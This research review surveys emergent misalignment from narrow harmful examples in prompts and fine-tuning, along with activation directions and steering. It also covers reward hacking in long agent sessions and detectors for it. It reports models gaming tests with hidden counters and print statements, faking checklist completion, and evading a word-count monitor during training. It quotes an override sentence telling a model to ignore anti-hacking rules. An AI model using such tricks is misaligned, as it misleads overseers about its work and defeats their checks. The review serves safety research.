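In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no mention of the flaw. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about other subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that they gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, so the models had apparently learned something about the intent behind the code. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* treats this as one case of a wider tendency for models to extend a narrowly trained behaviour far beyond its original setting.

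Afonin and colleagues (2026) produced broad misalignment without any training, by putting narrow harmful examples in the prompt. They explain it as a conflict between staying safe and following the context, and found that instructions to prioritise the context made the misalignment stronger. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* reports a similar effect with personas. As the prompt included more facts associated with one persona, the rate at which Llama 3.3 70B identified as that persona rose along an S-shaped curve, with the turning point at about six facts. Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicts the same shape.

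Many-shot jailbreaking also uses harmful examples, but it ends with a harmful question that the model would normally refuse. Here the last question is harmless and the model has no reason to refuse it, so a lower tendency to refuse can't explain the bad answer.

### The same advice in two frames

The examples might cause misalignment simply because the model has read harmful text. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the harmful text fixed and changing how the prompt presented it. The text was eight pieces of bad advice about finance or extreme sports. In one version, each piece was an assistant's answer to a user's question, and the prompt ended where the next answer would begin. In the other, the answers appeared word for word as excerpts from documents to consult, without the users' questions.

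They then put 64 other questions to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and repeated the experiment with ten separate sets of advice. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

| Subject of the advice | Shown as examples | Shown as documents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
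| Finance | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 points |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 points |

When asked about feeling isolated after moving abroad, the model given the examples recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family. When given the documents, it suggested learning some phrases and getting to know people.

The result looks solid for this model. The difference had the same sign in all ten sets, and people who labelled 320 of the answers without knowing the condition found a similar gap. The difference also remained when Liu and colleagues dropped every question related to money, physical risk, medicine, crime or vulnerable people. On the remaining 35 questions, the finance examples led to misaligned answers 28.6% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the documents.

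### Content and continuation

Examples and documents differ in several ways at once. Liu and colleagues separated these by presenting one set of financial advice in different formats.

| How the prompt presents the advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers to continue | 37.5% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as negative examples | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
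| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to imitate it | 52.3% |
| Documents | 0.0% |
| The same documents, with an instruction to imitate them | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout has almost no effect by itself. The advice matters when the prompt presents it as behaviour to continue.

A factorial experiment tested whether the instruction to imitate was enough to cause misalignment without harmful content. It combined either harmful or safe documents, matched in length to within two words, with either a neutral prompt or an instruction to imitate. On the 35 unrelated questions, harmful finance documents with the instruction produced misaligned answers 54.3% of the time. The other three combinations produced none.

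That interaction isn't very surprising. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, it is what we would expect from ordinary instruction following, because a model told to imitate reckless text should write recklessly. The plain examples are more interesting because they include no instruction to imitate anything.

### Who wrote the earlier text

Another factorial experiment varied the source of the harmful advice and whether the last message asked the model to continue in the same way. The advice appeared either as the assistant's own earlier turns in a real conversation or as tool output (text returned by a program the model had called). The table shows the rate of misaligned answers for Gemini and xAI's Grok 4.1.

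| Model and subject | Assistant's turns, neutral | Assistant's turns, told to continue | Tool output, neutral | Tool output, told to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0.0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok, finance | 0.0% | 35.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Grok, sports | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

Liu and colleagues measure how much the source matters by subtracting the effect of the instruction on tool output from its effect on the assistant's turns:

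$$\Gamma = (E_{\text{assistant, continue}} - E_{\text{assistant, neutral}}) - (E_{\text{tool, continue}} - E_{\text{tool, neutral}})$$

Here $E$ is the rate of misaligned answers. For finance, $\Gamma$ is about 3 points in Gemini and 34 in Grok. So Gemini continued harmful text from either source, while Grok mostly continued only harmful text that seemed to be its own. Grok's gap is large but uncertain, because it was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

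In the neutral column, Gemini gave misaligned answers 53 to 58% of the time when the finance examples were written out in a single message, but only 4.8% of the time on the same questions when they were real earlier assistant turns. This differs from many-shot jailbreaks on Llama, where Ackerman and Panickssery found that harmful examples worked much better as the assistant's own turns. Gemini may treat a list of examples with an open space at the end as a pattern to complete, and a new user message as a fresh request.

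The effect also depends heavily on the model. Grok showed a smaller gap between examples and documents (10.9 points for finance), and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 showed a weak one. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none in a small screening test. Most of the open models refused or became incoherent, even with 128 examples. In a Gemini run with one set of financial advice, misalignment fell from 40.6% with two examples to 7.8% with 64, as the model refused more often. One set isn't enough to separate the effect of the number of examples from that of their content, but the run shows no sign of the steady growth seen in many-shot jailbreaking.

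### Detecting harmful text is not enough

A filter for harmful text would flag both the finance examples and the finance documents, although misaligned answers were about 50 times as common after the examples. Blocking both would stop a model from reading documents that cause almost no misalignment, such as a collection of bad financial advice that a user wants it to criticise.

The filter could also miss prompts that cause the shift. A short description of a misaligned character, without any of the advice, led Gemini to give misaligned answers 68.8% of the time. The text around the harmful part can also change the outcome. When Liu and colleagues attacked Gemini with bad advice and an instruction to continue it, 40 to 56% of the answers were misaligned. When they kept the attack the same but added a system message marking the text as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 answers in each of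 four tests were misaligned. Dai and Patel's results with mixtures of harmful and harmless exchanges also suggest that the surrounding text matters.

A probe on the model's activations has the same problem. If its training data contrasts prompts that contain harmful text with prompts that don't, the probe may learn to recognise the text. To learn the shift, it would need training prompts that present the same text in different frames.

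### A direction that tracks the shift

Liu and colleagues looked for such a signal in gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They averaged its activations at layer 12 of 24 in the four combinations of content and instruction, and computed

$$d = (\bar h_{\text{harmful, imitate}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful, neutral}}) - (\bar h_{\text{safe, imitate}} - \bar h_{\text{safe, neutral}})$$

This subtraction removes what harmful text or the instruction adds by itself. Suppose one component of the activation is 0 with safe text and a neutral prompt, 3 with harmful text alone, 2 with the instruction alone and 9 with both. The result is $(9-3)-(2-0)=4$, the part that appears only when the two occur together.

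The direction worked well as an indicator. On questions that weren't used to find it, the same contrast was larger along $d$ than along any of 100 random directions, and a direction found with financial advice worked equally well for sports. But shifting the activations along it didn't control the behaviour. With harmful text and the instruction to imitate, 20.3% of answers were misaligned. Subtracting increasing amounts of the direction gave 12.5%, 12.5% and 18.8%, while subtracting random directions gave between 6% and 22%. Adding the direction lowered the rate to 9.4%.

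Liu and colleagues conclude that the direction is only a correlate of the shift. Their negative result is limited because they pushed activations along the direction by fixed amounts and didn't reset the component along it to its value under the neutral prompt. The shift may also depend on other directions or form at a different layer. Their result does mean that a developer could have a vector that detects the shift well but can't be used to correct it.

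### Removing a direction during training

More successful interventions come from fine-tuned models. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, trained the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 on Betley and colleagues' insecure code. They mainly used low-rank fine-tuning, a cheaper method that leaves each large matrix of weights $W$ in place and adds the product of two thin ones:

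$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, full fine-tuning can change 25 million numbers. A rank-one update, in which $B$ has one column and $A$ has one row, has only 10,000.

They computed a persona direction as the difference in means between misaligned and aligned answers. During a new training run, they removed the component along this direction in the late layers every time the model processed an example. They then tested the model without removing this component.

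| What they removed during training | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.75% |
| The persona direction | 1.6% |
| A random direction | 4.4% |

The model still learned to write insecure code about as often as it did with the random direction removed (8.0% against 10.4%), so the reduction in misalignment doesn't seem to come from a general failure to learn. But the misalignment rates correspond to about 38, 13 and 35 answers out of 800, from one training run each, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

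The experiment also concerns how a model acquires a disposition when its weights change, whereas prompting involves no training run from which to remove anything. The result could still matter for prompts if the examples activate a direction that already exists in the model and that fine-tuning merely strengthens.

### Low-rank and full fine-tuning

Drake and Eberstadt also tested whether training moved the model's activations along the persona direction. They took the average change in activations from the original model to the trained one and computed its cosine similarity with the direction.

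| Training on insecure code | Misaligned answers | Cosine with the persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| Rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| Rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

Low-rank training moved the activations towards the persona direction, while full fine-tuning moved them away from it. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update is too constrained to create a separate mechanism for insecure code, so it uses a bad character that the model already represents, whereas full fine-tuning can create the separate mechanism.

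Full fine-tuning on the code produced almost no misalignment, so this table is not evidence that the two methods produce misalignment by different routes. Full fine-tuning also moved the model away from the persona direction when the training code was secure, so the reversal probably has little to do with harm. All the cosines are small. Even at rank one, the persona direction accounts for only about 3% of the squared length of the change ($0.17^2 \approx 0.03$).

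Fine-tuning on bad medical advice gives better evidence that broad misalignment can arise by several routes. Full fine-tuning on this advice made the same model misaligned in about 22% of answers. Removing the fine-tuned model's own persona direction while it answered reduced the rate from 21.4% to 9.8%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead had no such effect. Similar broad misalignment in two models can therefore depend on different directions.

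In a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, Drake and Eberstadt pushed the activations *away* from the persona direction during training on the medical advice. This raised misalignment from about 24% to 50%, whereas random pushes left it the same or lowered it. They think the training compensated for the push. For example, if fitting the data requires a component of 5 and the push subtracts 4, the weights must learn to produce 9, and they still produce 9 when the push stops.

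They conclude that removing the direction helps with insecure code but can backfire with openly harmful advice. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because the two experiments also differ in type of intervention, model size and training method. The type of intervention could matter because the model can learn to offset a push by producing a larger component along the direction, whereas removal sets that component to zero whatever its size. Removing the direction during full fine-tuning on the medical advice would show which difference matters.

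### How general is the direction?

Soligo and colleagues earlier found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets had similar misalignment directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. This now seems to hold only for some datasets. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found an average similarity of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice in OLMo, but −0.04 between medical advice and insecure code. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also found directions specific to each dataset, and no single vector for evil.

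Removing the wrong direction can make a model more misaligned. A version of OLMo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. If prompts behave in the same way, a developer can't safely use a vector from one kind of bad example to counter the effects of another. Instructions and demonstrations produced different vectors in simple tasks, which gives some reason to expect this.

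Li and colleagues also compared models trained on insecure code with prompted ones. In the trained models, questions tended to draw more harmful answers the closer their activations in the original model were to those of the training data. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.75 in the trained models and +0.43 in models prompted with eight examples. They take this as evidence that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from a change of persona.

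The comparison is weak evidence about narrow examples in prompts, however, because the eight examples were broadly evil answers to general questions. The distance was measured from insecure code, which the prompted models had never been given, so there was no reason for their behaviour to vary with that distance. A fair comparison would put insecure code in the prompt and measure the distance from that code.

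### A subspace made from prompts

Nadaf comes closer to connecting prompts with training. He gave the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 the same answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the differences in activations had to come from the description. He extracted four directions from these differences for each of four subjects, and the four sets overlapped far more than random ones would.

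Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random ones made no difference. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. So directions found using prompts can cause broad misalignment, and fine-tuning seems to depend on them to produce it.

But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data. Broad misalignment may therefore have disappeared because the training no longer taught the model anything harmful. The prompts also explicitly described a reckless speaker, much like the prompts researchers use to make persona vectors. A few examples of bad financial advice might change the model in a similar way, or they might work through a different mechanism.

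### Comparing a prompted model with a trained one

No published experiment appears to have tested whether narrow examples in a prompt shift a model's activations in the same direction as training on those examples does. One difficulty is finding a suitable model. Gemini and Grok are susceptible to such examples, but outside researchers can't record their activations, and most of the open models that Liu and colleagues tried resisted the examples. Gpt-oss-20B is a possible choice, since it gave misaligned answers a fifth of the time when told to imitate harmful text.

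Researchers could fine-tune one copy of the model on bad financial advice and put a few pieces of the same advice in the prompt of another. For the same unrelated questions, they would compute two average changes in activations:

$$u = \bar h_{\text{trained}} - \bar h_{\text{original}} \qquad w = \bar h_{\text{imitate}} - \bar h_{\text{neutral}}$$

Here $u$ is the change caused by training, without any advice in the prompt, and $w$ is the change in the original model when the prompt includes an instruction to imitate the advice. Both should be measured on the same fixed answers, as in Nadaf's method, so that differences in what the models write don't affect the result. Subtracting the corresponding changes for safe advice would remove the general effects of training and of the instruction.

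The cosine similarity between $u$ and $w$ would be a useful first measurement. In Drake and Eberstadt's tests, directions from repeated low-rank runs on the same insecure code had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so that range is about as high as one could expect. But a low value wouldn't be conclusive, because a small shared component could still cause most of the behaviour.

The deciding test would be to reset the component along $u$ to its value under the neutral prompt, at every later layer and each token of the answer, while leaving the harmful advice and the instruction in the prompt. Comparing the share of the prompted shift this removes with the share removed by resetting a random direction would show how much of the shift the training direction carries.

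If resetting $u$ fails, repeating the reset with $w$ would help to explain why. If resetting $w$ works, the prompt has its own compact carrier, and vectors from fine-tuned models are the wrong tool for blocking the shift. If neither works, the shift probably depends on several directions, or on changes that differ from question to question. Researchers could then look for its source among the attention heads. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) does this for fine-tuned models by inserting their heads' outputs into the original model one at a time, and the same procedure would work with head outputs from a prompted run.

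## Reward hacking in long agent sessions

In a long agent session, a model works on a task over many turns, running commands and reading the results, so most of its context is its own earlier work and the feedback on it. This history can lead the model into bad conduct, just as text written by an attacker can in a jailbreak. The best-studied kind is reward hacking, where the model raises its score without doing the task as intended.

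### Learning to game a task within one prompt

Researchers first described in-context reward hacking in 2024. In the essay experiment by Pan and colleagues, GPT-3.5 graded its own edits. Human graders saw steady improvement only in grammar and punctuation, one of the four qualities in the rubric. Their scores for depth, detail and style levelled off after the first round or fell in later ones. Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and the judge share blind spots because they are the same model, and that their shared history leads them to the same mistakes. They also describe a concurrent study in which a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to attract more engagement, and the tweets became more toxic.

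McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, tested whether models would cheat if they could keep trying. In the main task, the model had a checklist of unfinished research jobs and got a high reward only if it edited the checklist to make them look finished. After each failed attempt, the model saw its reward and wrote a reflection on how to do better, and all of this stayed in the prompt for the next attempt. GPT-4o mini never cheated in 10,000 single attempts, but it did in 2% of sessions with repeated attempts. Three other OpenAI models almost never cheated in single attempts, but did so at rates of up to 97% with repeated attempts.

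Extra attempts alone don't explain this. Zero successes in 10,000 attempts suggests a rate below about 0.03%, so ten independent attempts would succeed at most about 0.3% of the time. The history must have made cheating more likely. But these tasks offered no honest way to earn a high reward. In some transcripts, the model was also trying to help by finishing the remaining jobs, although according to the prompt it was too late to do so.

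Both groups used models available to outsiders only through OpenAI's online service, so neither examined activations. In the checklist sessions, text may carry part of the failure. Once the model has written a plan to mark unfinished jobs as done, attention heads can attend to that plan during every later attempt. A vector might have helped to produce the plan, but subtracting the vector afterwards would leave the plan in the prompt.

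### Context or training?

In these 2024 experiments, the weights stayed fixed, and the differences in behavior came from the history in the context. Other models hack because their training rewarded hacking, and the context only gives them an opportunity. A vector set by the context can carry only the hacking that the context causes, so what an experiment can show about task vectors depends on which kind of case it studies.

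Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, on coding problems by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely. During training, some copies of each model could overwrite the function that ran the tests and others couldn't. All the copies could then overwrite it on new problems. Phi hacked 99.9% of the time with access during training and 2.5% without it. Llama's rates were 78.9% and 1.9%, so in both models nearly all of this hacking depended on the training.

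In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and varied the prompt. They gave Qwen3 8B programming problems with tests that it couldn't edit. When the prompt told it to pass "by any means necessary" and allowed it to print the expected outputs directly, it took shortcuts in about 22% of attempts. Without that permission, the rate was 0.9%. But when the model could edit the tests, the wording hardly mattered, and it took shortcuts 16.3% of the time with "by any means necessary" in the prompt and 19.5% without. Being able to edit the tests was enough for the model to take shortcuts without being prompted to, and its inclination to do so presumably came from training.

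### A direction for hacking

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) studied much longer sessions. It used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks with corrupted tests that, for example, require two different outputs for the same input. No honest solution can pass, but a model can cheat by recognising the test inputs, or by keeping a hidden counter and changing its answer on the second call. Of 103 transcripts of Qwen3.5-27B, up to 120 turns long, 42 ended in a successful hack. Nobody told the model to cheat. The failing tests gave it a reason to, but it may have learned the habit in earlier training, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tests from that of training.

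A second language model labelled the transcripts in segments of about a sentence. In a *hack* segment, the model heads towards cheating. In a *decline* segment, it rejects cheating or accepts that its honest solution will fail. Meek and colleagues used 24 of the hacked transcripts to compute a vector for each class $C$:

$$v_C = \frac{1}{|R_C|}\sum_{r \in R_C}\big[\mu_r(C) - \mu_r(\text{rest})\big]$$

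Here $R_C$ is the set of transcripts that contain such segments, $\mu_r(C)$ is the average activation over those segments in transcript $r$, and $\mu_r(\text{rest})$ is the average over the other segments in the same transcript. Because both averages come from the same session, differences between tasks cancel out, whereas a comparison of hacked transcripts with clean ones would have included them.

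The hack and decline vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.35, even though they represent opposite choices. Both kinds of segment tend to come late in a stretch of reasoning, when the model is about to act. To remove what they share, Meek and colleagues scaled both vectors to length one and subtracted:

$$u = \frac{\hat v_h - \hat v_d}{\lVert \hat v_h - \hat v_d \rVert}$$

With a cosine of 0.35, the shared part makes up about two-thirds of the squared length of the hack vector, since $(1+0.35)/2 \approx 0.68$, and the remaining third lies along $u$. An alarm that used the plain hack vector would therefore respond largely to the model being about to act. To check this, Meek and colleagues built a separate vector for nearness to the next action from reasoning that contained no hacking or declining. Its cosine with the shared part was 0.63.

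The subtraction doesn't remove this completely. A model that declines to hack usually submits the work as it stands, so pushing the model away from hacking along $u$ also pushes it towards finishing.

### Capping and subtracting

Meek and colleagues intervened along $u$ at layer 35 on every token of the model's reasoning, using either subtraction or capping. Subtraction lowers every projection by the same amount. Capping works as it did on the Assistant Axis, but with an upper limit and at only one layer. Suppose four tokens have projections of −10, −9, −10 and 12. A cap at −8 changes only the last one, lowering it to −8. Subtracting 6 lowers all four and leaves the last one at 6, still far above the others.

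Each setting was run twice on 30 impossible tasks, and also on the original versions of those tasks to see whether the model could still write working code.

| Intervention | Hacks | Honest submissions | Original tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Anti-hacking instructions in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap at −12 | 0% | 75% | 72% |
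| Subtract 2 | 3% | 80% | 72% |
| Subtract 6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Add a trained vector (strength 16) | 0% | 92% | 82% |

All of these interventions reduced hacking a lot, but the differences between them are mostly too small to interpret. Each percentage comes from 60 runs, so 3% is two runs and 10% is six. The effect on coding ability is also uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for the untreated model's solve rate runs from 65% to 83%, so the results rule out a collapse in ability but not a loss of several percentage points. The strongest argument for capping over subtraction is therefore that it alters activations less, rather than that it prevents more hacks.

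Reducing hacking also doesn't always increase honest work. With the cap at −12, a quarter of the runs ended with neither a hack nor an honest submission, up from 13% without intervention.

Meek and colleagues used gradient descent to train the vector in the last row to make 108 hacking sentences less likely and sentences such as "I should not reward hack" more likely. As with the trained vectors for simple tasks, this vector's success doesn't show that the model computes anything like it during a session.

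The anti-hacking instructions, a simple list of principles, worked about as well as steering. Meek and colleagues argue that instructions are fragile. Most of the improvement disappeared when they added one sentence to the user's message, supposedly from the task's owner, telling the model to ignore any rule that kept it from passing the tests. They report this test only for the instructions, so it doesn't show whether a capped model would resist the same sentence.

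### Outside coding

Subtracting $u$ also lowered hacking on 309 non-coding requests from an existing collection of gameable tasks, from 42% to 28%, without producing more broken answers. This took a strength of 24, compared with 2 to 8 in the coding tasks. A vector trained to promote short refusals to cheat lowered hacking to 6% but raised the share of broken answers from 4% to 11%. The published results for these requests don't include capping along $u$ or the anti-hacking instructions.

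Meek and colleagues also had the model write short stories in which someone must answer an awkward question, such as whether a stereo was already broken when its owner posted it back to the manufacturer. The character lied in 33% of the stories without steering. Adding 16 units of $u$ raised this to 56%, while subtracting 16 lowered it only to 27%. In one of the six stories, about an exaggerated CV, subtracting $u$ raised the lying rate from 70% to 90%.

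These results suggest that $u$ represents something broader than cheating on tests, perhaps trickery in general. When Meek and colleagues decoded $u$ into words, the top results included "trick" and "disguised". But the more effective trained vector decoded mainly to digits and blanks, so decoding is again a poor guide to a vector's effects.

### Spikes before a hack

Meek and colleagues noticed that the projection onto $u$ became especially volatile shortly before the model mentioned or carried out a hack. They hypothesised that brief spikes precede a hack, so the maximum projection over a stretch of tokens would predict one better than the mean would. If the context set a task vector partway through a session, for instance after the tests had failed several times, we might instead expect the projection onto that vector to rise and stay high.

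The mean and maximum projections can rank two sets of tokens in opposite orders. If 97 of 100 tokens have a projection of 0 and three have a projection of 20, the mean is 0.6 and the maximum is 20. If all 100 have a projection of 2, the mean and maximum are both 2.

In an appendix, Meek and colleagues used the last stretch of reasoning before each tool call to predict whether the call would write hacking code. They controlled for how far the session had progressed and how often the model had already submitted. As they expected, the maximum was consistently more predictive than the mean.

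This fits a model that decides repeatedly whether to cheat. The labels also support this, because all the decline segments come from transcripts that ended in a hack, so the model declined to cheat at one point in the session and cheated at another. A constant disposition can't explain why both happen in one session, although it could affect how likely the model is to cheat each time.

However, the method would hide some sustained shifts. Suppose an activation has two components, and the context holds the first at 5 throughout a transcript. The second is 3 in hack segments and 0 elsewhere. The hack vector is then

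$$(5, 3) - (5, 0) = (0, 3)$$

The method subtracts whatever all the segments of a transcript have in common, so it removes any signal that is sustained throughout the session. It would also remove part of a shift that began halfway through. So $u$ is good at finding what distinguishes the moment of hacking, but its spikes are weak evidence that no other direction stays high for the whole session. Researchers could look for such a direction by comparing impossible and ordinary versions of a task at the same stage, before any hacking begins.

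Spikes also don't rule out a task vector that comes from the context. In the word tasks that Li and colleagues studied in Gemma 3, the effective vector appeared just before each answer and was mostly absent between answers. A model could rebuild a "pass the tests" vector in the same way just before each file edit. However, the model sometimes declines to reward hack in the same session, which is evidence for a decision.

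The subtraction results are harder to reconcile with spikes. The caps range from 0 to −16, which suggests that projections vary by much more than 2 units. Subtracting 2 should therefore barely lower a tall spike, yet it reduced hacking from 27% to 3%. Capping at 0, which removes the part of every spike above 0, reduced hacking to 10%. With 60 runs per setting, the gap between 3% and 10% could be chance, but the effect of subtracting 2 is too large to dismiss. A small change at every token may add up over a long session, or it may lead the model to submit before it starts looking for a trick. Comparing the lengths of steered and unsteered sessions would help distinguish these explanations.

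### What a monitor would have to do

A developer could detect a sustained shift by checking the model occasionally, perhaps at the start of each turn. A monitor has to check every token to catch spikes, and it may have only a sentence or two to act. Some spikes may only reflect the model putting its plan into words, since $u$ comes from sentences where it does so. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning might also catch those.

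In longer sessions, a model is more likely to cheat at least once, and a monitor is more likely to raise a false alarm. If a model has a 1% chance of cheating at each decision, it will cheat at least once in about 26% of sessions with 30 decisions and 95% of sessions with 300. Halving the chance at each decision lowers these figures to 14% and 78%. An intervention that works well in short sessions may therefore be inadequate in longer ones. Similarly, a monitor with a 1% chance of a false alarm per turn will raise at least one in about 70% of honest sessions of 120 turns.

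### Does the context act through the direction?

If the context causes hacking through $u$, it must raise the projection onto $u$, and the higher projection must lead to the hack. Capping tests only the second step. It gives better evidence for that step than subtracting a fixed amount, because a mild cap acts only where the projection is high and leaves the rest of the reasoning alone. But as with the Assistant Axis, a low cap also acts partly as a push against $u$, and Meek and colleagues didn't compare it with caps along random directions.

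To test whether the context changes the projection, researchers would have to vary the context. The anti-hacking instructions are convenient for this because they lower hacking by 25 points. If they do so by lowering the projection onto $u$, then leaving them in the prompt but raising the projection to its no-instruction level should bring back most of the hacking.

Long sessions with and without the instructions are hard to compare because their text diverges after a few sentences, and tokens in one no longer correspond to tokens in the other. Researchers could avoid this by replaying a recorded session up to a point just before a hack, once with the instructions and once without, and continuing only until the next tool call. Both projections at the branching point would then come from the same words. This would measure the context's effect on a single decision, which is also the right unit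 if the model repeatedly decides whether to hack.

### Detecting attempts as well as successes

The detector built by Jiang and colleagues also relies on peaks. It scores each token from the activations of Qwen3 8B at two layers and averages the eight highest scores. The team measured how often a shortcut attempt scored higher than an honest attempt at the same problem, where 0.5 is guessing. The detector reached 0.987, while a version that averaged over all tokens reached 0.974. Peaks therefore help, but averaging over all tokens also captures most of the signal. These attempts had at most three turns of 600 tokens, and the detector scored the code as the model wrote the shortcut, so the result is weak evidence about spikes in the reasoning beforehand.

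Jiang and colleagues' main finding is that detectors work much better when their training labels count failed attempts to cheat as well as successful ones. An agent that deletes a failing test has tried to cheat even if another test still fails. When only successful exploits were labeled as cheating, failed attempts counted as honest work. On problems with editable tests, detectors trained this way scored between 0.133 and 0.650 at telling shortcut attempts from honest ones. A score below 0.5 means that the detector usually rated the honest attempt as more suspicious. Training on all attempts raised the scores to between 0.946 and 0.998. This also matters for the direction $u$, which comes only from sessions in which a hack succeeded, although the labels within those sessions cover failed ideas too.

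Detection using simple features of the finished files, such as which test cases the model had changed, scored 0.985 without any activations. The advantage of activations is that they can be read before the files are finished. The activation-based detector scored 0.794 a tenth of the way through the final turn and 0.917 halfway through. Jiang and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish detection before the model starts the shortcut, since it may already have begun by then.

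Comparing prompts with and without permission to cheat is a rough test for a sustained shift in the model's activations. Permission made shortcuts more than 20 times as common on problems with read-only tests. If it worked by holding the activations in a different state, the detectors might have scored even honest attempts higher with permission than without. For the detectors that read activations while the model was writing, the difference was at most 0.15 standard deviations. But every prompt in the detectors' training data contained such permission, so they weren't trained to detect its effect.

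A monitor can also fail once developers use it in training. Jiang and colleagues penalised the model during reinforcement learning when a monitor gave its output a high score. Strong penalties based on their activation detector cut cheating from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%. When the penalty came from a detector that counted words, the model learned to write shortcuts that the detector missed, and cheating rebounded to 46%.

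### Shortcuts, deception and awareness of evaluation

Wu and Tang asked which concepts accompany the reward hacking that emerged in their training. The models first tried to rewrite the tests but included checks that their own solutions failed. They then went back to solving problems honestly, received little reward, and after about 25 training steps began replacing the tests with print statements that always passed. On easier problems, where honest solutions received more reward, Phi never returned to hacking.

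For each of three concepts (shortcuts, deception and awareness of being under evaluation), they wrote pairs of sentences unrelated to coding and took the difference in means. One pair for shortcuts contrasts closing support tickets without fixing anything with solving the underlying problem.

The shortcut score rose with the rate of hacking during training. It separated hacking answers from others with a score of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for control directions such as formality and code style. The deception score rose only slightly, and the score for awareness of evaluation rose moderately in Phi but hardly at all in Llama. Wu and Tang conclude that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunism. The concepts overlap, though, since several of the shortcut sentences mention a metric or an evaluator. In Qwen3.5-27B, pushing along the hacking direction also made fictional characters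 lie more, so hacking may involve deception to a different degree in a larger model that reasons at length.

The directions hardly changed during training, with cosines of at least 0.99 between the original and trained models. Training seems to have moved the models along a shortcut direction that already existed. This is a change in disposition, but it is stored in the weights. Wu and Tang gave each answer a single score, so their results don't show whether the shift is steady or comes in spikes within an answer.

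Removing the activations' positive component along the shortcut direction whenever the models generated answers during training lowered later hacking from 99.9% to 72.3% in Phi and from 78.9% to 53.4% in Llama. Most of the hacking remained, perhaps because the models learned to hack without relying on that direction. Using the direction to reduce the reward for suspicious answers, without changing the activations, lowered hacking much further, to final rates of 24.9% in Phi and 15.1% in Llama.
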